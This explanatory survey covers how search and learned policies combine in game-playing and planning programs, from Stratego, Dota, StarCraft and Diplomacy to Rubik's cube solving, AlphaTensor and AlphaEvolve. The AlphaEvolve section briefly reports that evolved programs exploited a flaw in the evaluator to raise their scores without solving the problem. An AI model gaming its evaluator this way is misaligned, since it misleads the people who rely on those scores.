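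| Program | Game | Learned components | Search during play | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | Stratego | Policy from self-play | None | About $3 million to $4.5 million |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Policy, value and belief networks from self-play | About 1.3 seconds a move on one H100 chip | Less than $8,000 |
| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | Evaluation function from ordinary chess | A few seconds a move on consumer hardware | No training for this game |

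### DeepNash and Ataraxos in Stratego

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego from about 5.5 billion games against itself and chose moves directly from its learned policy, without search. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that most strong players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

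Ataraxos, by Sokota and colleagues, needed only about 160 million self-play games. Training changed the policy in large steps at first and smaller ones later, and penalized it for becoming predictable too soon. This prevented the endless cycling that self-play can produce in games with hidden information. A fast simulator also reduced the training cost.

During play, a belief network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, Ataraxos plays up to 40 half-moves ahead from these arrangements, using its policy for both sides, and averages the value network's estimates of the positions it reaches. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the better moves, but keeps them close to the original policy. Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of each part:

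| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2,148 |
| Full search, without the pull towards the original policy | 1,733 |

Search added 123 Elo points but used about 300 times as much computation per move. Learned heuristics had to restrain this search as well as guide it, because without the pull towards the original policy, it made the program 362 points weaker than it was with no search. Sokota and colleagues attribute this drop to moves that exploit quirks of the program's own network and fail against other opponents.

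In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Ataraxos was clearly stronger and cheaper than DeepNash, but the comparison doesn't show how much search contributed to its lead, because the two programs also differed in learning method, networks and simulator. They never played each other, and DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

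Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, allows a closer comparison of play with and without search. Without search, Ataraxos's policy won 50-game series against three two-time world champions. Its closest result was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, although he had already had 50 games to study its style. The trained policy was thus already at champion level without search, and two 50-game series give only a rough estimate of how much search added.

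### Obscuro in Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move, and win by capturing the king. Search methods used in poker would have to cover the positions that are possible from one player's viewpoint, plus those that matter through chains of reasoning about what each player knows of the other's knowledge. There are at most about 1.6 million such combinations of hands in two-player hold'em, but there can be 10^18 such positions in Fog of War chess.

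Obscuro, described in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026), searches without listing every position consistent with the players' common knowledge. It keeps only the positions consistent with its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them for each move. It builds a game tree from the sample, solves it with a form of CFR and extends it with an exploration rule similar to AlphaGo's. It ignores positions that matter only through longer chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other knows. This shortcut has no general guarantee, but it makes search practical.

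Obscuro scored 97% in 100 games against players of varied strength, then beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Zhang and Sandholm call this a demonstration of "the power of search alone", but Obscuro also used the neural network of the chess program Stockfish 14 to evaluate positions. That network judges a position as if both players could see it, and Obscuro could use it only because its game is so similar to chess.

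Zhang and Sandholm also tested Obscuro with a crude handwritten evaluation that counted material and visible squares. The version with Stockfish's evaluation scored 81.9% against this version, a lead of about 260 Elo points. The crude version still scored 55% against the best earlier program, so the new search helped even without Stockfish's evaluation.

More thinking time brought diminishing returns. When given an eighth of a second, the program scored 56.4% against a version of itself given a sixteenth, but when given 16 seconds it scored 52.3% against a version given 8. Over the whole range, eight doublings multiplied the thinking time by 256 and added roughly 240 Elo points. The better evaluation function added about as many.

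### Search over guessed cards

Rubin tested a simpler method in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, which has about 2^101 possible combinations of hidden cards. The program guesses the opponent's cards many times, searches as if each guess were true, and averages the results. This is unsound in theory because a player cannot choose a different plan for each set of hidden cards.

Rubin's network learned by imitating the runner-up in a 2022 competition. Against the winner, ByteRL, which played without search, it won 26.8% of its games without search and 51.35% over 10,000 games with search. The network was the same in both cases, so the gain of nearly 25 percentage points came from search. The test covered only the battle phase, with identical decks, and the program exceeded the competition's memory limit.

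Rubin then trained attackers against fixed versions of each program. The attackers eventually won 90.1% of their games against ByteRL, 61.9% against a search with 16 guesses and 69.3% against one with 64. Both searches were harder to exploit than ByteRL, but they had access to the opponent's deck list. They also used less computation than in the 10,000-game test.

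## Human imitation and play without search in StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy, 2019 to 2026

AlphaGo combined imitation of human players, self-play and search. Later programs reached expert level in other games without one or more of these. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, DeepNash in Stratego and a 2026 agent for Generals.io chose every action directly from a learned policy. In Diplomacy, where players need allies, a program trained only by self-play played poorly with people, and researchers got better results by keeping the search close to a model of human play.

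### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program from the American company OpenAI. It acted 7.5 times a second, choosing each time from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. A plan that takes two minutes to produce a result therefore spans 900 decisions, about six times the number of moves in a game of Go.

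OpenAI Five did not look ahead. A network with 159 million weights and a memory of earlier observations chose the actions, with one copy for each hero. OpenAI trained it by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes successful actions more likely but limits each change. For each action in the practice games, training tries to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

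Here A is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. The ratio ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a successful action had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further.

Without search, the policy had to learn foresight during training. The standard setting weighted rewards over about the next three minutes. A skilled version won more games after the team continued training it with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes.

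OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, played 80% of its practice games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for planning at several levels, but found that it mainly needed to train at a larger scale.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

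OpenAI Five learned without human games, but its developers used human knowledge of Dota 2 to design extra rewards for events such as collecting resources, and to write fixed rules for buying items. The program played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes.

Berner and colleagues used much of the computation while they were still changing the design. When they trained a new program from scratch with the final settings, training took only 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new program won over 98% of its games against the original.

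### AlphaStar and the value of human games

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command up to hundreds of units in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put the number of possible choices at each step at about 10^26. They built DeepMind's AlphaStar without search partly because search would have needed an accurate model of the game.

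AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This imitation policy alone ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then improved it in a "league" of agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, practised against themselves and against past opponents that were hard to beat. Nine other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. The exploiters made training less likely to cycle through strategies that each beat the last but lost to an older one. In a smaller test, adding them raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

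Each of the 12 AlphaStar agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs. According to DeepMind (2019), the finished agents played on the official server under the same conditions as people and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Each ran on a single consumer graphics card and was limited in how fast it could act. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so these games do not show how well it would have done against players who had studied it.

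Vinyals and colleagues also measured how much AlphaStar depended on human games:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies taken from human games as extra guidance | 1,540 |

Removing human data lowered the agent's rating by almost 1,400 points. On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot has 418, so the version without human data could barely play.

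Reinforcement learning that started from human play added only 84 points to imitation, while a penalty for drifting away from human play added another 380. The penalty helps with exploration. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, so ordinary reinforcement learning may abandon aircraft before it learns to use them well. The penalty keeps the policy trying such strategies for longer.

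The test shows that AlphaStar's method depended on human data at the scale tested. It does not prove that StarCraft requires human data, because it used one map, one pairing of races and less training than the full program.

### Generals.io

A 2026 program learned a simpler strategy game, Generals.io, with far less help. Players spread armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and try to capture the opponent's general, whose location is hidden at first. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network of 15 million weights by PPO, starting from random play. The network practised only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

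The finished agent ran on a laptop processor without search. Over two months on the public ranking ladder, it won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The second result is more likely to be luck, since an agent equal to its opponent would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

The researchers still had to make early learning easier. A network that moves at random almost never captures a distant general, so they first placed the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and widened the gap in stages. Hand-designed rewards would also have sped up early learning. In shorter tests, agents trained with them led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48.

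Straka and colleagues found signs that the network had learned to infer hidden information. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, one part of the network focused on the correct block of nine squares in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This does not show that the policy used the information to choose moves.

The Generals.io agent shows that superhuman play with hidden information does not always require a league, human games or shaped rewards. AlphaStar may still have needed them. Generals.io has about 5,000 possible actions a turn, compared with 10^26 in StarCraft, and the researchers' simulator could run more than 40 million turns a second on one GPU.

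Beating people is also a lower standard than playing an unexploitable strategy. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding even an approximate equilibrium for StarCraft or Dota as computationally infeasible. It proposes using human games differently, by starting self-play from positions people have reached and letting the program work out its own moves from there. In tests with artificial data, this reduced exploitability in enlarged versions of small card games.

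### Why self-play alone fails in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, including the move of another player's unit, and players can rarely make progress without this support. Most research before 2022 used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot send messages and must signal their intentions through moves.

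Suppose two allies in Diplomacy, Anna and Ben, want to take a province from a third player. Anna can attack with Ben's support, or Ben can attack with Anna's, and both plans work equally well. If both attack, their units block each other, and if both offer support, nobody moves. Copies of one program can settle on either plan in self-play, but they cannot work out from the rules which one people use. Unlike an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker, a Diplomacy strategy can therefore be perfect among its own copies and fail with people, and more computation does not solve the problem.

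*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human games. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, but a Diplomacy player can have more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn, and all players move at once. DORA therefore used a network to propose a small set of actions for each player, looked one turn ahead, and computed an approximate equilibrium over those actions.

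In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, used one-turn search with networks trained on human games. Equal players would score 14.3%:

| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
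|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did even worse among six DORAs, so DORA was not simply weak. Agents from DORA's two training runs, which used the same method, also failed to cooperate with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play had settled on different conventions in each run.

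The same experiments show that search helps in Diplomacy when it builds on human play. A network that only imitated people scored 2.1% against six SearchBots, while an agent with the same network design and one-turn search scored 13.9%.

### Search that stays close to human play

Search can still drift away from human conventions if it treats human play only as a source of suggestions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built on a method that makes closeness to human play part of the goal. It chooses the policy π that maximises

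Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)).

- Q(a) is the estimated value of action a.
- τ(a) is the probability that a policy trained on human games gives to that action.
- The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π equals the human policy and grows as they move apart.
- λ sets how heavily the divergence counts.

The policy that maximises this expression gives each action a probability proportional to

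τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose one move with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and search estimates their values at 0.4 and 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the first move's weight is 0.8 × e^4, or about 43.7, and the second's is 0.2 × e^6, or about 80.7, so the second move's probability is 80.7/124.4, or about 0.65. With λ at 1, the weights are about 1.19 and 0.36, and the second move's probability is only about 0.23. The second move's probability approaches 1 as λ shrinks toward zero and falls back toward the human rate of 0.2 as λ grows.

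For a fixed λ, the human policy here keeps the same weight however long the search runs, whereas in AlphaGo the influence of the human-trained prior faded as simulations accumulated.

In Diplomacy, the value of an action also depends on what the other six players do, so the program repeats the calculation over many rounds. In each round, it draws a value of λ for every player, samples their actions from the resulting policies, and uses a value network to evaluate the position one turn later. It then updates the average value of each action.

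The 2022 program, Diplodocus, usually drew these λ values from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1, to represent people who stick to common habits to different degrees. It then chose its own move with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, a value advantage of 0.001 multiplies the odds of an action by about 22,000. Diplodocus therefore modelled the other players as human-like but played almost purely its own best response to them. It used the same kind of search in self-play training, with the human policy held fixed.

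### Diplodocus and Cicero in games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and a fourth program, BRBot, in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, all anonymous. BRBot had trained to win against pure imitations of human players. These are the results of the four programs and the best-placed person among the 43 participants with at least five games:

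| Participant | Rank | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-placed person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players or than BRBot, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

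In games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored an average of 29% and 28%. A program that started from human play but then trained without being kept close to it averaged 15%. As with AlphaStar, starting from human play helped much less than staying close to it throughout training.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation by message. It used a search that stayed close to human play to choose its moves and predict those of other players, and a language model to write messages that fitted its plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

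### Predicting human chess moves

Search plays a smaller role in predicting people's moves than in beating them, because it finds strong moves that people often miss. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a model trained on games from the chess site Lichess. It predicts a player's next move without search, using the recent positions and both players' ratings. It matched the human's choice in 57.1% of about 884,000 test positions from blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes.

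An earlier model, Allie, matched 55.7% of the moves in the same test without search and 55.9% with it. Search added only 0.2 percentage points even though it used policy and value estimates learned from human games and ran longer where the model predicted a person would think longer. Monroe and colleagues gained more from a better network design, and Maia-3 had less than a quarter of Allie's weights.

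Search helps more when predicting the moves of the strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines a smaller version of Maia-3 with Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes 16 likely moves, Stockfish searches each one, and a small network uses the results to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. This raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1% for blitz players rated above 3000 on Lichess.

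Matilda had more training data from strong players than Maia-3, so the whole gain cannot be credited to search. Carlson therefore trained smaller versions with and without search results on identical data. The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move actually played. Search reduced it by these amounts:

| Player's rating | Stockfish's search | Leela Chess Zero's search |
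|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 9.6% | 6.6% |

Search improved the prediction most when Maia-3's top move failed tactically and the human avoided it. It could make the prediction worse when the human didn't play the move the engine recommended.

For players rated between 2500 and 2800, Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1%. This is weak evidence that search doesn't help predict their moves, because Matilda received no search results for their blitz games, which made up most of the data.

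Carlson's experiment in Go compares skill levels more fairly because it supplied search results for both amateurs and professionals. Search made almost no difference to predictions for strong amateurs. For professionals, it reduced log loss by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and 2.2% in games from 2025. The 2014–15 games predate AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so the professionals had used their own calculation to find moves that the search also favoured, rather than learning them from superhuman programs.

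## Planning and design problems outside games, 2018 to 2026

Planning and design problems have no opponent, but a search program can treat them as one-player games. The position is the current state of the problem, a move is a permitted change to it, and the player tries to find the best sequence of moves that reaches a goal. A one-player search can ignore unpromising moves more safely than a chess program can, because no opponent can exploit an oversight. The search may miss a better solution, but any solution it finds still works if it models the effects of its moves correctly.

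### A* search

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding a cheap path to a goal. For each state x that the program reaches, it calculates

f(x) = g(x) + h(x).

Here g(x) is the cost of the path so far, and h(x) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. The program repeatedly removes the state with the lowest f from its list and adds the states that can be reached from it in one move. It stops when the state it removes is the goal.

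Suppose a map has a start S, a town A and a goal G. The direct road from S to G has length 5, the road from S to A has length 1, and the road from A to G has length 3. The heuristic estimates the distance from A to G as 2. For each place it reaches, the program computes f, the distance travelled so far plus the estimated distance remaining. From S, this gives f = 1 + 2 = 3 for A and f = 5 + 0 = 5 for G. The program explores A first because its f is lower, finds a route from there to G with total length 1 + 3 = 4, and returns that route.

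If the heuristic had estimated 6 from A, the town's total would have been 7, and the program would have taken G at 5 and returned the worse route. An overestimate can make the search miss the best route, while an underestimate only slows the search. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible, and with one, A* always finds a cheapest path.

Weighted A* multiplies g by a number λ between 0 and 1, which usually makes the search faster and its solutions longer. With λ at 0.2, A's total in the first example is 2.2 and G's is 1.0, so the program takes the direct road. With λ at 0, the program follows the heuristic alone, a method called greedy best-first search.

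### DeepCubeA and Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible states, and only one of them is solved. A program that turns a scrambled cube at random will almost never reach it, so it has no successes to learn from. Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, avoided this problem in 2019 by starting from the solved cube and scrambling it with 1 to 30 random turns. Their program, DeepCubeA, trained a network to estimate how many turns each scrambled cube needed. The training target for a state s was

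J′(s) = the minimum, over all 12 possible turns, of 1 + J(next state),

where J is the network's current estimate, set to 0 for the solved cube. If the best turn leads to a state that the network puts six turns from the solution, the target is seven. Accurate estimates therefore spread outwards from the solved cube.

DeepCubeA then used the network as the heuristic in weighted A*, with λ set to 0.6. It solved all 1,000 test cubes and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. For another 36.4%, its solution was two turns longer than the shortest. The search could not guarantee a shortest solution because the network sometimes overestimated the number of turns remaining.

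Agostinelli and colleagues compared DeepCubeA with hand-built solvers that always find a shortest solution. They also tested it on sliding-tile puzzles with 15 and 24 tiles:

| Problem | Hand-built solver's average time | DeepCubeA's average time | DeepCubeA's shortest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-tile puzzle | 0.002 s | 10.28 s | 99.4% |
| Rubik's cube, random scrambles | 2.20 s | 24.22 s | 60.3% |
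| 24-tile puzzle | 4,240 s | 19.33 s | 97.0% |
| Rubik's cube, three hardest known states | 13,561 s | 18.77 s | 100% |

The learned heuristic saved time only where exact search had become very slow. The times are only roughly comparable because DeepCubeA ran on four GPUs. The learned heuristic also needed far less memory, using 0.06 gigabytes for the cube compared with 182 gigabytes for the hand-built solver's tables.

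More search during training did not help, in contrast to AlphaGo Zero. Computing the training targets by looking two turns ahead instead of one made training take five times as long and gave similar performance. Agostinelli and colleagues also found that MCTS was slow on these puzzles and often produced solutions many moves too long.

In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) found shortest solutions more than 98% of the time, which showed that the earlier 60.3% was not a limit of learned heuristics. Their program combined a different learned estimate of distance with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising states at each step.

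### Planning chemical syntheses

Chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backwards. They identify simpler molecules that could react to form the target, then repeat the process for those molecules until they can obtain every ingredient. *Planning Chemical Syntheses with Deep Neural Networks and Symbolic AI* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2018) treats this as a one-player game. A position is a set of molecules, and a move replaces one of them with the ingredients of a reaction that produces it. The player wins when every molecule in the set is on a list of available building blocks.

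Their 2017 preprint, *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, describes how the program narrows the search. The program had extracted reaction rules from the chemical literature, and an average molecule matched about 46,000 of them. A policy network trained on about 12 million published reactions ranked the rules, and the search considered at most the top 50. A second network rejected reactions that were unlikely to work. Chemists seldom publish failed reactions, so the researchers generated 100 million artificial ones to train this network.

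The program searched with MCTS and a selection rule like AlphaGo's, but used playouts instead of a value network. How easy a molecule is to make depends on the available building blocks, and chemists often disagree about it, so a fixed value function would have been hard to learn.

Segler and colleagues trained the networks on reactions published before 2015 and tested the program on 497 molecules first reported later:

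| Search method | Solved within 60 seconds | Solved with up to three runs of 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS with the learned policy | 92% | 95.2% |
| Best-first search with the learned policy | 71% | 84.2% |
| Best-first search with a hand-coded heuristic | 4% | 55.5% |

The preprint's text gives 45.6% instead of 55.5% for the hand-coded heuristic, which does not change the ranking. Replacing that heuristic with the learned policy produced the largest gain, and MCTS added a smaller but substantial one. The tree mainly reduced search time. Random playouts from the same policy, without a tree, solved 89.5% of the molecules in the longer test but took an average of 276 seconds each, compared with 13 for MCTS.

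In a double-blind test, 45 chemists chose between the program's route and a published route of the same length for each of nine drug-like molecules. They preferred the program's route in 57.0% of cases. Chemistry World's *Organic chemists prefer routes plotted by software to those of other chemists* presented this as a preference for the software's routes. Segler and colleagues concluded only that the chemists did not significantly prefer the published routes, and described the choices as generally balanced. In a second test, the chemists preferred the program's routes to those from the hand-coded search in 68.2% of cases.

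The chemists judged the routes on paper, so the test does not show how often the reactions would succeed in a laboratory. The program also could not plan routes to natural products or reliably handle stereochemistry, the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. Jonathan Goodman, a chemist at Cambridge who was not involved, told Chemistry World that natural products and stereochemistry are both central to organic synthesis.

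### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such shortcuts into a game. It starts from a tensor, a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products of entries contribute to each entry of the answer. At each step the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and the tensor S changes by the rule

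S(t) = S(t−1) − u ⊗ v ⊗ w.

The symbol ⊗ means that the entry at position (i, j, k) of the subtracted grid is u(i) × v(j) × w(k). Each step corresponds to one multiplication. The lists u and v give the combinations of entries to take from the first and second matrices, and w determines where the product goes in the answer. If the tensor reaches zero, the steps form a correct algorithm. Each step deducts one point, so the algorithm with the fewest multiplications scores highest.

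DeepMind's AlphaTensor played this game with a version of AlphaZero's method. Most of the interesting cases have more than 10^12 possible moves, so the search examined only a sample drawn from the policy. AlphaTensor also trained on artificial problems made by adding up randomly chosen steps. Finding the steps that reduce a tensor to zero is hard, but a tensor built this way has a known solution, as does a cube scrambled from its solved state. Training on both these examples and the real game worked much better than training on either alone.

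Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) reported that AlphaTensor started without knowledge of existing algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's. It then found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. This works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. The researchers combined AlphaTensor's algorithms to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

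An algorithm with fewer multiplications does not always run faster, so the team also rewarded AlphaTensor for finding algorithms that ran quickly on particular chips. According to ActuIA, the resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used ones on the same hardware. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) notes that training took a week on 64 TPUs.

### MuZero and video compression

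Video compression software has to decide how many bits to use for each frame. If it uses too many on a quiet opening, it has too few left for a busy ending. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make these decisions. MuZero searches with a learned model instead of exact rules. For each frame, it chose a compression setting from 0 to 255, aiming for the best quality within a target file size.

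Video compression has no opponent, so MuZero was rewarded for improving on its own earlier attempts. It received +1 if it compressed a video better than the running average of its past attempts at that video, and −1 if it did worse. Staying within the target size took priority, and quality mattered only if both the new attempt and the average met the target.

During training, MuZero ran 200 simulations before each decision. The finished controller used only the policy because encoding has to be fast, so search helped only by producing better training data.

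On 3,062 test video clips, MuZero used 4.72% fewer bits than the standard compression software for the same quality, measured by comparing pixels, and a modified version used 6.28% fewer. When quality was measured with VMAF, which is intended to reflect how people perceive video, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. MuZero exceeded the target size in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard software. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic.

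### AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

Google's AlphaChip arranges macros, the large components of a computer chip, by placing them one at a time. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits it as the first system to treat this task as reinforcement learning. Google's 2020 paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compares the method with human experts, a placement program called RePlAce and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. It also keeps some that make the layout worse, which helps it escape mediocre layouts, but it accepts fewer of these as the search goes on.

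Critics argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak versions of older methods. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the critics' first tests had left out AlphaChip's pre-training on other chips and used too little computation. A version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) revised after this exchange began therefore tested AlphaChip both from scratch and from the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024. It also used a stronger form of simulated annealing. Annealing and human designers still did better than AlphaChip.

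The reply also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. The critics answered with a 532-macro test in which annealing found a better layout in much less time. Production use shows that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough for real chips, but not that a well-tuned older method would have done worse. The critics' tests do not cover the chips Google built. AlphaChip is therefore weak evidence that learning improves on conventional search in this field.

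### Programs written by language models

AlphaTensor built each algorithm one multiplication at a time. FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, and AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, search among complete computer programs written by a language model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe AlphaEvolve's procedure:

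1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program. They also supply an evaluator, a function that scores any proposed program and that AlphaEvolve cannot change.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the best correct programs to the database and returns to step 2.

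AlphaEvolve can use a technique called MAP-Elites to keep the best program in each of several categories, such as short and long programs, so that different approaches have time to improve. If its database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it might soon fill with near-copies of one program.

AlphaEvolve's language model suggests which options to try, much as a policy does in tree search. But Monte Carlo tree search builds a solution step by step and has to estimate the value of unfinished ones, while AlphaEvolve changes finished programs and measures each one directly. It needs no value function and does not pass results back along a tree. A later prompt can also combine ideas from several successful programs, whereas the branches of a game tree stay separate.

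AlphaEvolve also leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the database holds everything the search has found about a problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which retrains the model on the problem being solved. The paper used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. The problem suits this method because a computer can check such a grid exactly.

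Other successors include AdaEvolve and EvoX, both cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), and CORAL, a multi-agent system cited in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026).

The results can only be as good as the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes programs that returned an unexpected type of data, which exploited a flaw in the evaluator and raised their scores without solving the problem. Researchers disagree about how much repeated improvement adds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) is sceptical, as its title indicates, and an earlier planning experiment got strong results without feeding any programs back to the model.

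### Heuristics for classical planners

A classical planner is a general-purpose program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Its problems are grouped into domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write a heuristic for each of eight domains. They requested 25 Python programs per domain, tested them on training problems and kept the best.

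For block stacking, the model DeepSeek R1 wrote a simple heuristic that estimates the number of moves by adding one for each misplaced block and two more for every block on top of it. The heuristic can overestimate, but this was acceptable because the planner used greedy best-first search and accepted plans of any length. The planner also checks every action, so a poor heuristic can slow the search but cannot produce an invalid plan.

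The test problems were much larger than the training problems, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. The last column, calculated from the published results, leaves out the two domains where R1's heuristics did exceptionally well, block stacking and a tool-collecting task called Spanner:

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Solved, of 720 | Solved in the other six domains, of 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
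| None | Python | 120 | 84 |
| FF, a widely used hand-made heuristic | Python | 243 | 189 |
| Best hand-made heuristic | C++ | 324 | 250 |
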